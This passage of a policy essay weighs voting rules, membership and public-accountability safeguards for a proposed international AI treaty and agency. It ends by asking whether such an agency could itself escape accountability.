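The 129 smallest members, from Chile down to Tuvalu, have about 720 million people in the UN's 2025 estimates, or 9 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion. In principle they could adopt a treaty text by a two-thirds vote against the wishes of governments representing nearly everyone else, although it would bind only the states that ratified it. The 65 smallest, with fewer than 80 million people, or about 1 per cent of humanity, could block such a vote. The small states are unlikely to act together, since they include Switzerland, Cuba, Singapore and Eritrea, which seldom want the same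 thing. Even so, calling this rule democratic requires further argument.

In *General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness*, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) propose weighting each state's vote by its population, the size of its economy and an equal share for membership. If the three count equally, a state's voting weight is

(share of population + share of world output + 1/193) ÷ 3.

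The results below are based on rough output shares of 12 per cent for the smallest 129 states, 24 per cent for India and China together, and 20 per cent for the United States.

| Share of votes | One state, one vote | Population only | Mixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 129 members | 67% | 9% | 29% |
| India and China together | 1% | 35% | 20% |
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 8% |

If votes depended only on population, India and China could together block any two-thirds decision. The mixed formula avoids that and leaves the 129 smallest countries just short of a blocking third. But it gives the United States, which has about three-quarters of the relevant computing power, 8 per cent of the votes. No recent American government would be likely to accept that on a matter it considers vital. At the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend largely on economic size, the United States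 has about 16 per cent and the biggest decisions need 85 per cent, so it can veto them.

The Montreal Protocol has a rule that might suit AI better. Its parties can tighten limits on ozone-destroying chemicals only if two-thirds of those voting agree, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group can impose limits on the other. An AI treaty could require similar majorities among states with frontier developers and states without them. But the first group would have only two or three states, so each would again come close to having a veto.

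### Guerreschi's assembly

All these rules assume that a body already exists. Guerreschi (2024), a campaigner based in Rome, wanted to remove vetoes from the writing of the treaty as well. *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* proposed that as few as seven diverse states agree on the mandate of a treaty-making assembly and the rules for electing it. Every other state could then join, but the United States and China could join only together.

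*Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposes an assembly in which states' votes would be weighted by population and GDP for a fixed number of years, while the world closed its gaps in literacy and internet access. The assembly would design an agency along the lines of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority that no state could veto. The assembly would also set up a joint AI laboratory costing more than $15 billion, with temporary economic advantages for states that joined early.

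The model for the global AI convention is the one that wrote the US constitution in 1787. *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* recounts that five states met first, and that the later convention agreed by simple majority on a text that would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had approved it. The analogy is better than it first looks, because the existing rules required all thirteen states to accept any amendment, and the convention got round them. However, those states already had a common congress and had just fought a war together. The constitution also bound only the states that ratified it, and Rhode Island held out until 1790, when it faced being treated as a foreign country for trade. Nobody can put comparable pressure on the United States or China.

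Guerreschi's other precedent is the International Criminal Court, which small states and a coalition of campaign groups helped create. Governments adopted its statute in 1998 by 120 votes to 7. The United States and China were among the seven, and neither has joined. So an assembly of this kind could probably produce a treaty, but the treaty would face the same difficulty as any other without those two countries.

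The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which he runs, seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. By late 2026 it had moved from courting many states to courting about a dozen people who might influence President Trump, and was holding private consultations in Washington on a treaty led by the United States and China. That approach may well be more realistic, but it is very different from an open assembly.

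### Everyone, or only democracies

A treaty open to every state must admit governments that reject free elections and independent courts. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates political systems, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. That figure includes India, whose classification as an autocracy is contested. A treaty restricted to democracies would exclude the governments of most of those people, including China's.

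The best argument for including every country is that countries can agree on a safety rule without sharing political values. An engineered virus would kill people under any constitution, and governments that despise each other's politics can still want to prevent the same accident. Excluded countries would also have little reason to comply. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped to negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that some developing countries had asked whether "safety" was a way to keep AI from them, and suspected a repeat of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She sees more agreement on safety now, but a club of rich democracies would revive the suspicion. Guerreschi's campaign also argues that many "undemocratic" states are about as democratic as Western ones, but that claim is hard to defend and weakens the case for universality.

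Supporters of a democratic treaty can answer that members would have to define "harm" together. A government that jails its critics might ask for rules against AI that disturbs social order, then cite an international duty when it censors chatbots. Free expression groups have already raised a similar objection to the UN cybercrime convention. A practical argument about detecting cheating seems stronger to me. Whistleblowers and staff interviews are among the few means of verification that could work soon, and they depend on people who can speak without going to prison. A journalist in Beijing would take a much greater risk by exposing a Chinese violation than one in Oslo would by exposing a Norwegian one.

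The claim that democracies would agree on stricter rules among themselves is less convincing. Hoxtell mostly describes like-minded governments weakening a text to suit one another. The line between democracies and other states is also unclear, since Azerbaijan is a member of the Council of Europe.

The dilemma becomes easier if governments pursue the two aims in separate treaties. A universal treaty could cover a short list of catastrophic dangers, and states that accept democratic standards could protect elections and individual rights in another, as the Council of Europe convention is meant to do. The drawback is that, under the universal treaty, Chinese developers would answer to inspectors but not to the Chinese public.

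### Safeguards that a treaty could include

**Parliamentary consent** usually comes when negotiators can no longer change the text. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly urged member states to apply the AI convention fully to companies when ratifying, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, but it could not require them to, and Ukraine has already chosen otherwise. If a treaty body can tighten the rules afterwards, states could also be bound by rules their parliaments never approved. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object when the Commission changes the computation threshold. A treaty could give national parliaments a similar period and set a minimum number of objections, so that no single parliament could block a change.

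**Public reporting** needs an explicit duty to publish. The Council of Europe convention requires Parties to report to the Conference, but it does not require anyone to publish the reports. Hoxtell expects the first Parties to set the pattern, and warns that demanding full disclosure could deter others from ratifying. UN human-rights committees accept rival reports from campaign groups as well as the governments' own, which makes it harder for a government to leave out its failures.

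**Access for independent researchers** would serve both democratic aims. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators rather than companies decide which researchers may study the internal data of the largest online platforms. The same arrangement for AI would let researchers examine how a model answers questions about an election and whether a developer's safety claims are true. Access to a model's weights is riskier than access to platform data, so some of this work would have to be done on secure premises.

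**Complaint rights** could extend to an international body. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, on public participation in environmental decisions, lets any member of the public complain to an international committee that a government has broken the treaty. The committee cannot award damages. Even without that power, a similar committee for the AI convention would have given the cleaner whose housing benefit was wrongly stopped a place to complain if her own country had ignored the convention.

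**Whistleblower protection** has to cover an agency's own inspectors as well as developers' staff. In 2019, leaked documents showed that inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) disputed its findings about an attack in Douma, Syria. The OPCW accused two former inspectors of breaching confidentiality, and its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for the attack. Even if the OPCW was right, an independent channel might have dealt with the inspectors' complaint before governments used it as propaganda.

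Paying for delegates to attend would be the cheapest of these measures. Sending two delegates from each of 75 poorer states to four meetings a year, at $5,000 a trip, would cost $3 million a year. A seat is of little use to a government with nobody who can understand an evaluation report, so delegates would also need the UN's training network and planned fund for AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists both among Guterres's July initiatives. Remote access would save money too, and some delegations in Strasbourg asked for it in 2023.

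### Whether the agency itself could escape control

An agency strong enough to stop a frontier developer might itself become dangerous. Guerreschi names "authoritarian capture" as one of three possible outcomes of the race to superintelligence, and his coalition's memorandum includes enforcement measures meant to prevent it.

International organisations have escaped accountability before. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. When victims sued in New York, the UN relied on its legal immunity, and an American appeals court upheld it in 2016. An AI agency would probably have the same immunity unless its treaty limited it. It would also have good reasons to keep secrets, since publishing the details of a dangerous model could help criminals. And if it ran the most capable models itself, few outsiders could check its claims about them.

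An agency can answer too readily to one powerful government. In 2002 the United States pushed for the removal of José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and its members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Giving members more control over an AI agency would not necessarily make it more accountable to the public, because the richest members might be the first to use that control.

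The objection is strongest against a joint laboratory with its own income, because member states could not discipline it by withholding contributions. It is much weaker against an agency that inspects, publishes its findings and leaves enforcement to national courts, because developers could challenge the agency's mistakes and other experts could repeat its tests. Keeping the laboratory separate from the inspection agency would help, as would outside auditors, a court that could hear claims for damage, and a mandate that expired unless members renewed it. The expiry date is the least reliable of these safeguards, because after ten years hospitals and armies might depend on the laboratory's models, and few governments would vote to switch them off.

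Any such agency should also be compared with the present arrangement, in which a few companies make these decisions and answer mainly to their investors and to the government of the country where they are based. A farmer in Ghana has no vote in those companies or in that country. An inspectorate that published its reports and had a complaints committee would give her a little more say, while a secret laboratory with full immunity might give her none.
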